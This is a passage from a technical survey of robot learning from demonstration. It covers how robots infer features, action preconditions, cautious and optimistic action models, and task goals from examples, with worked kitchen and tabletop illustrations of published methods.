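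The program searches for additional predicates by building candidates from a fixed grammar and keeping those that reduce the planning time estimated from the demonstrations. In the block example, the program invented four predicates, which correspond to holding a block, not holding it, having an empty hand and a block having nothing on top of it. Silver and colleagues tested the method in four robotic planning environments. With 50 to 200 demonstrations, the learned predicates let a planner solve new tasks quickly, including tasks with different numbers of objects and longer plans than in the demonstrations. The method outperformed six alternatives.

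Several of the new predicates describe enabling conditions, such as an empty hand. The method's criterion, faster planning, does not favor frame conditions in the same way. The method would record whether a vase is intact only if that made planning faster, for example because a broken vase blocked the robot's way. This criterion conflicts with the request by Klassen and colleagues for models that capture more than an objective needs. The method also receives the goal with each demonstration, so it does not have to infer what the task requires. It can only invent predicates that it can compute from the numbers in the state, which a designer chose.

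### How a missing feature misleads a reward learner

In inverse reinforcement learning, we can calculate how much damage a missing feature might do. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied a learner that sees fewer features than its teacher. For example, a self-driving car with distance sensors and cameras might see fewer than a human driver.

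Their example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 point. At every step the learner has to move one cell left or right. The best policy is to go to the right end and alternate between the two cells there. But the learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell, so it can learn from the demonstrations only how often and how soon the teacher is there. Going to the left end and alternating between the two cells there gives exactly the same figures, so the learner may adopt that policy, which is the worst possible, even when the teacher demonstrates the best one.

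When the learner is missing features, the teacher can sometimes limit the damage by demonstrating imperfect behavior. If the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between it and the cell to its right, the learner might confuse this only with alternating between the middle and the cell to its left. That mistake loses far fewer points than staying at the left end.

Haug and colleagues define the *teaching risk* to measure this problem in general. The true reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features, with the list of weights **w** scaled to length 1. The learner's view is a matrix *A* that turns the full list of features into the list the learner receives. The teaching risk is

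ρ = max ⟨**w**, **v**⟩ over all **v** with A**v** = 0 and ‖**v**‖ ≤ 1

Here **v** is a feature change that the learner cannot see, and ⟨**w**, **v**⟩ is its effect on the reward. The teaching risk is therefore the largest effect that an invisible change of length 1 can have. It ranges from 0, when the learner sees everything that affects the reward, to 1, when it sees none of it.

In the row of cells, the middle cell is worth nothing, so the teaching risk is 1. The risk would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also tell when it is in the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it could tell when it is in the leftmost cell as well. In the kitchen, the weights were 10 for the cup, −1 for each step and −3 for a broken vase. Scaled to length 1, they give a teaching risk of 3/√110 ≈ 0.29 for a robot that cannot see the vase, compared with 0.95 for one that cannot see the cup.

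The risk limits how much worse than the teacher the learner can do. If the learner's policy π_L matches the teacher's policy π_T on every feature the learner sees, then

|R(π_T) − R(π_L)| ≤ ρ · ‖μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)‖

where R is a policy's expected total reward and μ is the list of its expected feature totals, both with later steps counting for less. Haug and colleagues also propose an algorithm by which the teacher adds features to the learner's view, each time choosing the one that lowers the risk most. To use it, the teacher has to know the true weights and what the learner can see. A homeowner who has never thought about the vase knows neither, so the result is more useful for understanding the problem than for detecting it.

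However, the demonstrator's behaviour can provide evidence that a feature is missing. Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is not optimal under any reward function the learner can construct, except the trivial one that is zero everywhere. For example, a demonstrator who walks six steps around the vase appears to waste two of them if the learner has no feature for the vase.

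A before-and-after example lacks this clue because it doesn't show the route. If all the examples are successes, the permissive specification always fits them. A contradiction can arise only if the demonstrator also marks failures. For example, if the demonstrator marks a failure because the vase broke, but the robot didn't record the break, the recorded pair may be identical to one from a success. No specification can both accept and reject the same pair, so either a feature is missing or one of the labels is wrong.

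### Teaching the robot a feature it lacks

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) uses this kind of misfit to decide when a robot needs a new feature. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot has no feature for the distance to the laptop, so its existing features cannot explain the push.

To detect this, the robot assumes that people choose a corrected path τ with probability proportional to e^(βR(τ)), where R(τ) is the path's reward according to the features the robot already has. A large β means people nearly always choose paths with a high reward, while a β of zero means their choices are unrelated to reward. The robot estimates β from the correction. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot adjusts the weights of its existing features. If it is below the threshold, the robot concludes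 that its features are insufficient and asks the person to teach it another.

The person does this with *feature traces*. To teach closeness to the laptop, they place the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. The feature should decrease steadily along each trace, from about 1 to about 0. A neural network learns to assign a value φ(s) to every state by comparing states in pairs. The method takes the probability that state *s* has more of the feature than state *s′* to be

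e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

which allows for occasional slips of the hand. Every pair of states within a trace is a training example, and so is every pair of starting points and every pair of end points, which should have equal values. Ten traces of 21 states each therefore provide 10 × 210 + 2 × 45 = 2,190 comparisons. The new feature starts with a weight of zero. The robot then goes back to the push it could not explain, uses it to adjust the weight and plans a new path.

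Bobu and colleagues tried to teach six features to a robot arm with seven joints. These included the height above the table, keeping the cup upright, staying 30 cm away from the laptop in the horizontal plane, and keeping a distance from a person. An expert who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces for each feature and 40 for the two most complex. The researchers then compared the learned feature values with the true ones in 10,000 states across the arm's range, many of them far from any trace. They also ran a user study in simulation with people who were new to the method. They report that their method needed less data, and produced rewards that generalized better, than one that learns a reward directly from the raw state through full task demonstrations.

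The raw state consisted of 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, plus a matrix for the orientation of the robot's hand. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because of accidental correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues trained each feature on only one of the two, which meant someone still had to know in advance which one mattered. The raw state also limits what the robot can learn. If it records only where a vase is, the robot can learn closeness to the vase, but it cannot learn from any number of traces whether the vase is cracked. Even with a sensor for cracks, a trace would have to lead from a broken vase to an intact one, so in practice people would teach closeness as a stand-in.

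An extension of the method, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn from complete demonstrations instead of corrections. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates how to combine them. Without corrections, the robot gets no unexplained push to show that a feature is missing, so the person has to think of the vase before teaching begins.

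## Learning the unchanged conditions an action needs

Even with good features, a robot cannot plan until it knows what its actions do and when they work. It can learn both from *transitions*, each of which consists of the state before a single action, the action, and the state after it. A before-and-after example contains less information, because it may span many actions and doesn't identify any of them.

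An action's effects are easy to learn because they are the differences between the states before and after it. Agostini, Torras and Wörgötter, in *Efficient Interactive Decision-making Framework for Robotic Applications*, give the example of a robot opening a door. The door is closed before the action and open afterwards, so the difference gives both the effect, that the door opens, and one precondition, that it starts closed. The door must also be unlocked, but it is unlocked in both states, so the difference does not include this condition. A robot that learns only from the difference will later try to open locked doors.

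The unlocked door is an enabling condition. A single transition does not distinguish it from irrelevant features, so 512 sets of enabling conditions fit the kitchen example. But the robot can test an enabling condition itself, which it cannot do with a preference. For instance, it can try to open a locked door.

### Dropping conditions that a success did without

The simplest method is elimination. After its first success, the robot assumes that every feature value that held beforehand was necessary. If the action later succeeds without one of them, the robot drops that requirement.

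Suppose the kitchen robot stands at the cupboard with the cup in its gripper, and makes four separate attempts to put the cup in. The first attempt starts from the state in the original example. The table shows how the later starting states differ from it, which conditions may still be necessary and how many sets of enabling conditions remain:

| Attempt | Differences from the first attempt | Result | Conditions left | Possible sets |
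|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | success | all nine unchanged values | 512 |
| 2 | radio off, lamp off, plate on the table, cat's bowl empty | success | door unlocked, vase intact, window closed, floor dry, drawer shut | 32 |
| 3 | vase broken, window open | success | door unlocked, floor dry, drawer shut | 8 |
| 4 | door locked | failure | door unlocked (now certain), floor dry, drawer shut | 4 |

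The action cannot need the radio to be on, because the second attempt succeeded with it off. Before the fourth attempt, the floor was dry and the drawer was shut, so the locked door must have caused the failure.

Elimination never drops a necessary condition, because a necessary condition holds before every success. This assumes that the records are accurate and that the action has a single fixed list of necessary conditions, all of which the robot records as features. If the action fails even though everything left on the list holds, no list fits all the transitions. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, treat this as a sign that the examples contain errors or that the true conditions are not among the hypotheses. For example, the kitchen cupboard may have been full, and the robot has no feature for that.

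Irrelevant conditions disappear from the list faster when the starting states vary more. If each of the eight irrelevant features takes either value half the time, independently of the others, ten successes have a 98% chance of eliminating all eight. But if each has its usual value 90% of the time, the chance is only 3%, and on average almost three remain on the list.

A similar problem occurred on a real robot when Abdo, Kretzschmar and colleagues, in *Learning Manipulation Actions from a Few Demonstrations*, taught a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, by moving its arms through each action about ten times. Their program measures how much each feature varied at the start of the demonstrations and keeps the features that varied little, so it does not drop a condition because of a single exception. For features with discrete values, it measures variation by entropy, which is zero if the feature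 always had the same value and 0.47 bits if a yes/no feature had its usual value nine times out of ten. The designer sets the threshold that determines whether the program keeps such a feature.

The teacher had always placed the bottle upright on the table, and the robot learned that it could grasp a bottle only if the bottle was upright and white. When it later had to grasp a bottle lying down, it reported that the preconditions were violated. The teacher confirmed that the action was possible, and the robot dropped the condition. The robot had made the same mistake about the effects, so it also needed a new demonstration of the grasp.

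Abdo and colleagues also recorded 20 demonstrations of reaching for a block and repeatedly trained the robot on a random selection of them. With five demonstrations, the robot learned the action without any false conditions in 17 of 20 trials, and with ten it did so in all 20. These figures apply only when the demonstrations vary enough, since ten with the same upright bottle would have left the false condition in place.

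### What a cautious robot refuses to do

A list that still contains irrelevant conditions makes a robot overcautious, but it does not make its plans fail. *Safe action model learning*, a family of algorithms that Stern and Juba introduced in 2017, therefore keeps each condition on the list until the action succeeds while that condition is false. The robot performs the action only when all the remaining conditions hold.

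Aineto and Scala place this approach within a version space of possible descriptions of the action, with the cautious description at one edge. They prove that this description is *sound*, meaning that whenever it allows an action, the action will work and have the predicted result. Every plan a robot makes with it will therefore succeed if the assumptions behind elimination hold. They also prove that no other sound description based on the same transitions allows the action in more situations.

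This caution makes the robot reject many plans that would have worked. The cup is outside the cupboard in 512 kitchen states, and putting it away works in the 256 of these where the door is unlocked. The cautious description allows the action in one state after the first success, 16 after the second, and 64 after the third. It still rules out 192 states in which the action would work, including all those with a wet floor.

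A robot that acts only when every condition on its list holds cannot learn from its own experience that one of them is unnecessary, because it never acts without that condition. If the list includes a dry floor, the robot needs somebody else to demonstrate the action on a wet one, or permission to try it there and risk failing.

The transitions also leave some doubt about the action's effects. The floor was dry before and after all three successes, so the robot can't rule out that putting a cup away dries the floor. The same difficulty arises with goal conditions that are already satisfied. Here, though, it is harmless because a cautious robot acts only when the floor is already dry, and the floor will be dry afterwards whether or not the action dries it.

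An optimistic description, at the other edge of the version space, allows everything that the transitions have not ruled out. In the kitchen it allows the action in all 512 states until the fourth attempt fails, and then in exactly the 256 in which it works. Aineto and Scala call this description *complete* because it allows every plan that would work. Some of its plans will fail, but if a planner cannot find any plan with it, no working plan exists. A robot could use the cautious description to act, and the optimistic one to judge whether more examples might help it find a plan for a task that looks impossible under the cautious one.

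With enough successes and failures, the two descriptions converge on the true one. Aineto and Scala tested both on four standard planning domains, using half of the transitions for learning and half for testing. They scored each description by how well it distinguished possible transitions from impossible ones, penalizing both wrong permissions and wrong refusals. The optimistic description generally did better with few examples, and the cautious one overtook it with more. The cautious one did particularly well in a block-stacking domain, for which they had collected 882 failures and only 66 successes. Actions in such a domain have strict preconditions, so a strict description starts closer to the truth.

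### Adding conditions after a failure

Agostini and colleagues' robot starts with too few conditions for an action and adds more when the action fails. It may begin knowing nothing about what its actions do. When the robot is given a goal, a planning program uses the rules learned so far to look for a way to reach it. If the program finds a plan, the robot performs only the first action, compares the result with the prediction and plans again. If it finds none, the robot asks a human teacher for the next action.

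The teacher names an action but doesn't have to explain it or list its conditions. The robot performs the action and turns the difference between the states before and after into a new rule, which the planner can use immediately. As with the unlocked door, this rule leaves out the action's enabling conditions, so the robot will eventually apply it where one of them doesn't hold.

When a rule fails, the robot generates competing versions of it with the same action and effect but different preconditions. It creates them by adding feature values it observed before earlier successes, either one at a time or by combining the preconditions of versions that have done well. The version with the highest estimated probability of success replaces the failed rule, and the robot stores some of the best candidates for the next failure.

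The estimate needs some care because the robot has seen so few transitions. A version that succeeded both times its preconditions held has a success rate of 100%, while one that succeeded 20 times out of 21 has a rate of 95%, although the evidence for it is much stronger. Agostini and colleagues therefore use a formula that takes account of the cases not yet seen:

P = [n₊ + c(n_T − n₊ − n₋)] / n_T

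Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of successes and failures so far, n_T is the total number of cases to which the version applies, and *c* is the probability of success the robot assumes before it has any evidence. Each unseen case counts as a fraction *c* of a success. In their main experiments, Agostini and colleagues set *c* to 0.5 and n_T to 50. With these values, the version with two successes gets an estimate of 0.52, and the one with 20 successes and one failure gets 0.69. As the robot sees more cases, the estimate approaches the observed success rate.

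They tried the method on a form of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes objects around a grid. The robot had to bring a target object to a goal cell, often by first moving other objects out of the way. In one experiment, an industrial robot arm slid counters around a grid of three rows and five columns. The teacher told it to slide the target counter four cells left, from the top right corner to the goal in the top left. Only those two corner cells changed, so the new rule required only that the target be in the top right corner and that the top left corner be empty.

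Next, the researchers placed another counter in the second cell of the row. The robot applied its rule and pushed this counter into the goal, with the target behind it. It then added the condition that the second cell be empty. After a similar failure with a counter in the fourth cell, it also required that cell to be empty. When both cells were occupied, the robot planned two moves to clear the row before sliding the target across. Its rule still had no condition for the middle cell, because no counter had blocked the target there.

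Agostini and colleagues mainly compared their method with OBSERVER, an earlier system that keeps two versions of each action's preconditions. The most general version contains only what changed, and the most specific starts with everything that held before the action. In simulation, they gave both learners 400 puzzles on a five-by-five grid with 11 objects and averaged the results over ten runs. Their method had fewer unexpected results and, at every stage of learning, completed more plans without a surprise or a teacher's help. Early on, it was already completing 80% of plans this way. Both learners requested about the same number of actions from the teacher, and OBSERVER stored fewer rules.

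However, Agostini and colleagues ran OBSERVER inside their own framework. They left out its procedure for repairing a plan after an action fails, which uses the most specific preconditions, and the expert solutions it normally learns from before it starts. The comparison is therefore evidence that their way of adding conditions needs fewer examples than OBSERVER's, but not that their whole system would outperform the original OBSERVER.

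The method also found longer lists of conditions. On a grid of three rows and twelve columns, sliding the target along the top row required the ten cells in between to be empty. The robot learned all ten conditions after an average of 13 to 16 failures, depending on how many alternatives it considered at once. That is more than one failure per condition. Such failures do little harm when the objects are counters, but a robot that learned to handle vases this way would break several.

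Agostini and colleagues also tested the method on a humanoid robot, ARMAR III, which had to move a green cup to a goal position on a sideboard where other cups stood in the way. The robot needed four instructions from the teacher and had one unexpected result, from which it learned that the cell between a cup and its destination must be empty. They did not run OBSERVER on this task, so the test shows that the method can work on a real robot but not that it is better than OBSERVER.

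The method of Agostini and colleagues assumes that the robot's action caused every change between the two states. If the cat empties its bowl while the robot is putting the cup away, the new rule will list an empty bowl as an effect. They acknowledge that this assumption limits their framework to controlled environments "where the frame problem is not significant". They expect rules with accidental effects to fail so often that better ones will replace them, but they have not proved this.

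### Restoring wrongly dropped conditions

Elimination can wrongly drop a condition if an action has no single list of necessary conditions. This happens in a board exercise that Suárez-Hernández, Andriella and colleagues used in *User Interactions and Negative Examples to Improve the Learning of Semantic Rules* to test INPRO2, a program that lets a therapist teach a robot exercises for people with cognitive impairments by demonstrating them on an electronic board. In the exercise, odd numbers move horizontally to the rightmost column and even numbers move vertically to the top row, one cell at a time.

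INPRO2 merges rules that have the same kind of effect and keeps only the conditions they share. In the exercise, both kinds of move take a number from one cell to an empty one. After the first run, the program had merged their rules into one that let any number move from any cell to any empty cell. It had dropped the conditions on direction and distance because the two kinds of move did not share them.

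A forbidden move restores the lost conditions. During the second run, the teacher moved the number 113 one cell to the right. With the merged rule, the robot's planner found that 113 could jump directly to its destination, so the robot asked whether that would have been allowed. The teacher answered no. INPRO2 then split the merged rule and recombined the parts so that no rule allowed the jump. It learned the exercise with these two numbers from two runs and one forbidden move, but the resulting rules refer to 113 and 1722 individually, so another odd number would need further examples.

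Suárez-Hernández and colleagues also simulated 1,000 teaching sessions for each of four exercises. The program could not learn three of them without forbidden moves, however many demonstrations it received. In the fourth, in which one piece captures others, it needed an average of 18 demonstrations with or without forbidden moves.

The robot's choice of question affected the teacher's workload. In the odd-and-even exercise, a robot that tried to ask about a random move after every demonstration needed seven demonstrations and five questions on average. One that asked about suspicious shortcuts needed seven demonstrations and one question. Looking for shortcuts helped much less in an exercise about spelling words from left to right, because placing the letters in the wrong order doesn't save any moves.

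These forbidden moves differ from the failure at the locked cupboard because they are physically possible. A robot can put 113 in the wrong row, so it could not discover the rule by trying the move. The preconditions that INPRO2 learns describe what the exercise permits, and the robot depends on the teacher's answers to learn them, as it does to learn which outcomes are acceptable.

### Learning conditions from camera images

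The methods described so far rely on a designer to choose the features. *End-to-end action model learning from demonstration in collaborative robotics* (Zanchettin, 2025) derives them from images instead. A person guides a robot arm through an action, and a camera on the arm takes a picture before and after it. A program then marks the regions that differ between the two pictures. The appearance of these regions before the action becomes its precondition, and their appearance afterward becomes its effect.

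Zanchettin tested the system on assembling electrical push-buttons, where the robot had to place a plastic case in a holder and insert buttons into its two holes. Each action needed one demonstration. The system reached its goal in all 84 test runs, including 18 in which the goal was an arrangement not shown in the demonstrations. Since the features are tied to particular regions of the image, the same action in a different place needs a new demonstration.

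The system can only learn preconditions that the action changes, so it misses enabling conditions such as the unlocked door. The rule for inserting a button requires the case to be in the holder with its hole empty, but has no condition about the feeder from which the robot takes the button. If the feeder were empty, the planner would still choose the action. The 84 runs varied the parts and the goals but not conditions of this kind, so the perfect score doesn't show that the robot doesn't need them. The system also couldn't add the missing condition after a failed attempt, as the robot of Agostini and colleagues would, because it would first need a feature for the state of the feeder, and it creates features only from regions that changed during a demonstration.

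## Inferring the goal from start and end states

A robot that knows what its actions do, and when they work, still needs a goal to plan for. The obvious way to get one from a before-and-after example is to compare the two states and make the differences the goal. In the kitchen example, only the cup's position differs, so the goal is for the cup to be in the cupboard. Such a goal omits anything the demonstrator wanted that was already true at the start, perhaps including the plate's position. It may also include a change the demonstrator made only incidentally. By the mid-1990s, robotics researchers were combining demonstrations with an analysis of what the user intended. Later methods differ greatly in how they treat objects that nobody moved.

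### Learning functions from one text state to the next

*Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) presents SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive tasks. For example, the user numbers the first item of a shopping list and SMARTedit learns to number the rest. A state consists of the text, the cursor's position, the contents of the clipboard and the current selection. The program compares the states before and after each editing action and ignores the individual keystrokes, so a typo that the user corrects at once doesn't affect what it learns. Each example is therefore a transition across one editing action rather than the whole task.

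If a user moves the cursor from the beginning of line 5 to the beginning of line 6, the instructions "move to the next line" and "move to the beginning of line 6" both fit, but "move to line 7" does not. Mitchell's version spaces contain rules that answer yes or no. Lau and colleagues extended version spaces to functions that take one state and return the next. Such a function *h* fits an example with start state *i* and end state *o* if h(i) = o.

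Large version spaces can be built from smaller ones. A *union* contains every function from two spaces, and a *join* contains pairs, with one function from each. If the candidates for the cursor's new row are "line 6" and "the next line", and the candidates for its new column are "column 1" and "the same column as before", the join contains four pairs, each an instruction for moving the cursor. When every row function can go with every column function, the program can store the two lists separately and combine them only when necessary. With 100 candidates in each list, it would store 200 functions instead of 10,000 pairs.

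The column in this example is an unchanged feature. "Column 1" corresponds to the reading "required value", and "the same column as before" to "keep". Nothing corresponds to "free", because a function must return one particular column. If the kitchen robot learned functions this way, each of its nine unchanged features would have two readings instead of three, and 512 specifications would fit the first example instead of 19,683. A second example in which all nine features started with the opposite values would reduce the 512 to one.

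The method learns this quickly only because it assumes that the demonstrator intends a definite result for every feature. Someone who doesn't care about the radio may leave it on one day and switch it off the next, and no function of the starting state fits both examples. The assumption is reasonable in a text editor, where text that the user doesn't edit stays the same.

When several functions remain, SMARTedit applies them all to the new state. With the cursor on line 6, for instance, one function moves it to line 7 and the other leaves it on line 6. The probability of each result is the sum of the probabilities of the functions that produce it, and the user can step through the results in order of probability. The designer can give some functions a higher probability from the start. Lau and colleagues suggest that in a web page, a user is less likely to mean "634 characters forward" than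 "after the next table tag".

SMARTedit can reportedly generalize correctly from as few as one or two examples, and users in an informal study reportedly saved effort in general. They did not want to demonstrate more than one or two repetitions, so the designer's choice of candidate functions has to supply much of the information that further examples would otherwise provide.

### Programs that move some objects and leave others

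*Program Synthesis by Examples for Object Repositioning Tasks* (Feniello, Dang and Birchfield) describes a robot arm that learns to sort and pack objects on a table. An overhead camera records each object's position, orientation, size, shape and main colour. The teacher then drags pictures of the objects to new places on a tablet, and the system searches for a short program that turns the first arrangement into the second.

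The programs use a small language made for this purpose. The following one moves all red objects to the same place:

`things ['color @ 'red =] filter 13 27 1.57 moveall`

The command `things` lists every object, `filter` keeps the red ones, and `moveall` moves them to the point (13, 27) and turns them to 1.57 radians. Other commands take a limited number of objects, group objects by a property, or distribute them over several places. The language has about 50 commands, of which 14 can appear in a finished program.

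With 50 commands there are about 10¹⁷ sequences of ten, far too many to try. The system starts with the objects that the teacher moved to a particular place, and looks for a filter that separates them from the rest. It first tries simple filters, such as a single colour or a range of widths, and scores each one by how many objects it wrongly includes or leaves out. It then combines promising filters with "and", "or" and "not". The system builds hundreds of thousands of candidate programs from these filters within several seconds, runs them on the starting arrangement and compares the results with the demonstration. If several programs do equally well, it chooses the simplest, judged mainly by the number of parts.

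Objects the teacher left alone are negative examples. In one case, the teacher wanted to separate black pens from other office supplies. The first scene contained two black pens and three markers of other colours, and the system learned to move everything black. The second scene also contained three black erasers and a black marker, which the teacher left in place. The system then added a condition on the objects' proportions, and the new program moved only the pens.

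In another task, the teacher moved one red, one green, one blue and one black marker into a bin and left a second red marker on the table. After one more demonstration, the system had learned to move one object of each colour. It then did this correctly with pens, some of them in colours it had never seen.

Feniello and colleagues illustrate the method with six tasks, including sorting Go stones, filling tennis ball canisters and packing a router with its cables. Each task needed one or two demonstrations. They show the learned program handling one new arrangement per task but give no success rates over repeated trials, so it is hard to say how often the simplest program is the one the teacher meant.

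The method also assumes that the teacher had a reason for leaving each object where it was. In the office supplies task, the teacher put two markers and two pens into a tray and left others on the table. Feniello and colleagues took this as a sign that the number mattered, but a teacher might also stop because the compartment is full. An object already in the right place causes a different problem. If one black pen had started in the bin, a search for what distinguishes moved objects from unmoved ones would have counted it as evidence against the rule "black pens go in the bin".

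Unmoved objects help determine which objects the program moves, but the program has no frame conditions for them, so knocking an eraser off the table would not count as a failure.

### Three meanings of "the same result"

Even when the learner knows which object to move, "put it where the demonstrator put it" can mean several things. In *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn call the possible measures of success *effect metrics* and illustrate them with setting a dinner table. One metric compares absolute positions on the table, which suits placing the salad bowl in the centre. Another compares the objects' positions relative to each other, which suits placing the forks next to the plates. A third compares displacements, meaning how far and in which direction each object moved, which suits repeating a finished place setting for the next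 guest by moving each item in the same way as before.

Imagine a table with a cup, a plate and a jug, and measure positions in centimetres from one corner. The demonstrator moves the cup from (10, 10) to (50, 40). The plate stays at (30, 40) and the jug at (80, 20). The next day the cup starts at (20, 10), the plate at (40, 60) and the jug at (70, 10). If the robot applies one metric to all three objects, they have to end up in these places:

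| What has to match | Cup | Plate | Jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | (50, 40) | (30, 40) | (80, 20) |
| Displacement | (60, 40) | (40, 60) | (70, 10) |
| Relative position, leaving the plate in place | (60, 60) | (40, 60) | (90, 40) |

To match absolute positions, the robot has to move all three objects. To match displacements, it has to move only the cup, because the plate and the jug had zero displacement in the demonstration. To match relative positions, it has to move the cup and the jug.

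For an object that nobody moved, matching the absolute position amounts to "required value" and matching the displacement amounts to "keep". None of the three readings can express relative position, because it links the features of several objects. Alissandrakis and colleagues point out that all the displacement metrics they consider lead to the same movements if the objects start in the same places as in the demonstration. As with the plate in the kitchen, only a different starting position can distinguish the metrics.

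Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues (2005), in *An Approach for Programming Robots by Demonstration*, compared two of these metrics, relative position and displacement, using a system called JABBERWOCKY. A person moved and turned three blocks on a table while sensors recorded the blocks' paths. A simulated robot arm then tried to reproduce this single demonstration from four other starting layouts. With relative position, the arm reproduced the arrangement from all four. With displacement, a block ran into another block or the edge of the workspace in three of the four cases, and the system carried out as much of the movement as it could.

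JABBERWOCKY uses metrics chosen in advance; choosing them from the task and its context is left to a future module. It can also use a weighted mixture of metrics, but a mixture does not determine what the demonstrator meant. For the cup in the table above, giving equal weight to absolute position and displacement would produce a goal of (55, 40), which is wrong whichever of the two the demonstrator meant.

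### Unmoved objects as reference points

A robot that matches relative positions must also determine which objects to measure from. If only the cup has to be in the right place, and the plate and jug may stay where they are, the demonstration could mean "20 cm to the right of the plate" or a certain distance and direction from the jug. On the second day, the first interpretation puts the cup at (60, 60) and the second puts it at (40, 30).

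Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Effective Robot Task Learning by Focusing on Task-relevant Objects*, choose the reference object by how much it has moved. A camera watches the demonstration, and the program updates each object's *task relevance value* (TRV) at every time step:

TRVₜ = TRVₜ₋₁ + α · Iₘ / S − γ

Iₘ is the amount of motion in the image region the object occupies, and S is the region's area. The researchers set α to 10 and γ to 0.02 by trial. An object's value rises while the demonstrator moves it and then falls by 0.02 per step, so a value of 2 takes 100 motionless steps to return to zero. The program ignores objects whose value is below a threshold.

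By this measure, the program would treat both the plate and the jug as irrelevant. The teacher can prevent this by shaking an object at the beginning, which makes the program treat it as relevant throughout. Lee and colleagues took the idea from research on how parents exaggerate and repeat movements when they show something to a small child. But the teacher has to realize that the robot needs the hint. A before-and-after example would also leave out the shaking, because the teacher puts the object down before starting the task.

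Five volunteers each demonstrated two tasks five times with numbered blocks. In the first task, they placed block 1 to the right of block 4 and then block 4 to the right of block 1. The last move also put block 4 to the left of block 2, but the program chose the intended description, "to the right of block 1", because block 1 had moved more recently than block 2. The program identified the whole sequence of actions correctly in 22 of the 25 demonstrations of this task. In the other three, the volunteer hesitated while moving a block, and the program recorded an extra action.

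In the second task, the volunteers shook block 4, moved block 3 out of the way, and placed block 1 on one side of block 4 and then on the other. The program was right in 16 of 25 demonstrations. In eight of the nine failures, block 3 still had a high value from its earlier move, so the program could not determine whether the volunteer was placing block 1 next to block 3 or next to block 4. How quickly the value should fall depends on how fast people work, and Lee and colleagues say the best rates are difficult to find.

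An unmoved object can also determine which object the robot should pick up. *Semantic learning from keyframe demonstration using object attribute constraints* (Sen, Elfring and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants a robot to collect fruit of the same kind in a box that already contains one piece. The user guides the robot's arm by hand, and at each important step the robot records its own pose and the poses and attributes of all the objects. After one demonstration with an orange, the robot learns to put oranges in the box. After a second demonstration with another fruit, it generalizes to any fruit. After a third, it learns that the fruit it picks up must match the one already in the box.

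The fruit in the box never moves, and its kind is not an enabling condition, because the robot could place another piece beside any kind of fruit. But the robot needs to know what kind is in the box to tell which fruit to fetch. A filter that compares each object with a fixed colour or size, like the basic filters of Feniello and colleagues, cannot express a rule that depends on the fruit in the box. Sen and colleagues tested their method on three tasks involving different attributes and report that it also worked with objects the robot had not seen before. To teach such a rule, the user has to vary the fruit between demonstrations, including the piece that stays in the box.

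### Changes that were only a means to an end

A learner that treats every change as part of the goal can make the opposite mistake. In *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019), a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the crackers in the storage area, or may have moved them only because they were in the bowl's way. A robot that includes both changes in its goal will move the crackers to storage even in kitchens where they aren't in the way.

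Huang and colleagues divide a video of the task into segments, in each of which the person moves one object. For each segment they consider two explanations. One is that the person wanted the object in its new location, and the other is that they wanted to clear a path for another object. If the move achieved only one of these, that is the explanation. If it achieved both, the program compares how efficient the move was as a way of achieving each. It takes the probability of the observed path, given an intended result *g*, to be proportional to

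exp(−C(s→q) − C\*(q→g)) / exp(−C\*(s→g))

Here *s* is where the object started, *q* is where it ended up, and *g* is the intended result. C(s→q) is the cost of the path the person took, C\*(q→g) is the lowest cost of getting from *q* to *g*, and C\*(s→g) is the lowest cost of reaching *g* directly from *s*. A path longer than the result required gets a lower probability.

Count each 10 cm of movement as 1. Suppose the box starts 30 cm from the storage area, moving it 10 cm would clear the bowl's path, and the person carries it 30 cm straight to the storage area. The expression is e⁻³/e⁻³ = 1 for "in storage" and e⁻³/e⁻¹ ≈ 0.14 for "out of the way", so "in storage" explains the movement about seven times as well. Now suppose the storage area is 20 cm away, but the box has to move 30 cm to clear the path, and the person moves it exactly 30 cm. The expression is then e⁻³/e⁻² ≈ 0.37 for "in storage"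 and 1 for "out of the way", so the box was probably just an obstacle.

In both cases the cost of the observed path appears in both values and cancels, so the learner can compare them without seeing the box's path. If the move achieved both results and they were equally likely beforehand, the formula selects the one that required the longer move. To know what the box was blocking, the learner needs the bowl's path. A before-and-after example contains neither path, though a planner could propose a likely route for the bowl.

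To test the method, the researchers designed 24 cooking tasks in a mock kitchen and recorded four demonstrations of each. In every task, an object blocked one of the steps, and the goal sometimes included a new location for that object. The table shows how well several methods identified the goals. Precision is the share of the listed conditions that belonged to the goal, recall is the share of the goal's conditions that the method listed, and success means the list matched the goal exactly.

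| Method | Precision | Recall | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the last frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Every condition that a move achieved | 0.74 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Best earlier learning method tested | 0.76 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Motion reasoning | 0.88 | 0.91 | 47% |

The first method treats every feature of the final state as required, including features of objects that nobody touched. It misses almost no goal conditions, but more than two thirds of the conditions it lists are not part of the goal, and it never gets a whole goal right. Looking only at changes helps a lot, and considering why each change happened helps further, but motion reasoning still got the complete goal wrong in more than half of the tests.

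Motion reasoning considers only the objects that the person moved, so it places no constraints on the others. The experiment was a weak test of this drawback, because its goals concerned ingredients to cook and objects to move. A goal such as "the plate stays in the cupboard" would have favoured the first method.

Huang and colleagues also had a robot carry out an inferred goal in a real kitchen. The demonstrator had moved a sugar box out of the way, but in the real kitchen the box was not blocking anything. The robot cooked the tinned meat and left the box where it was.

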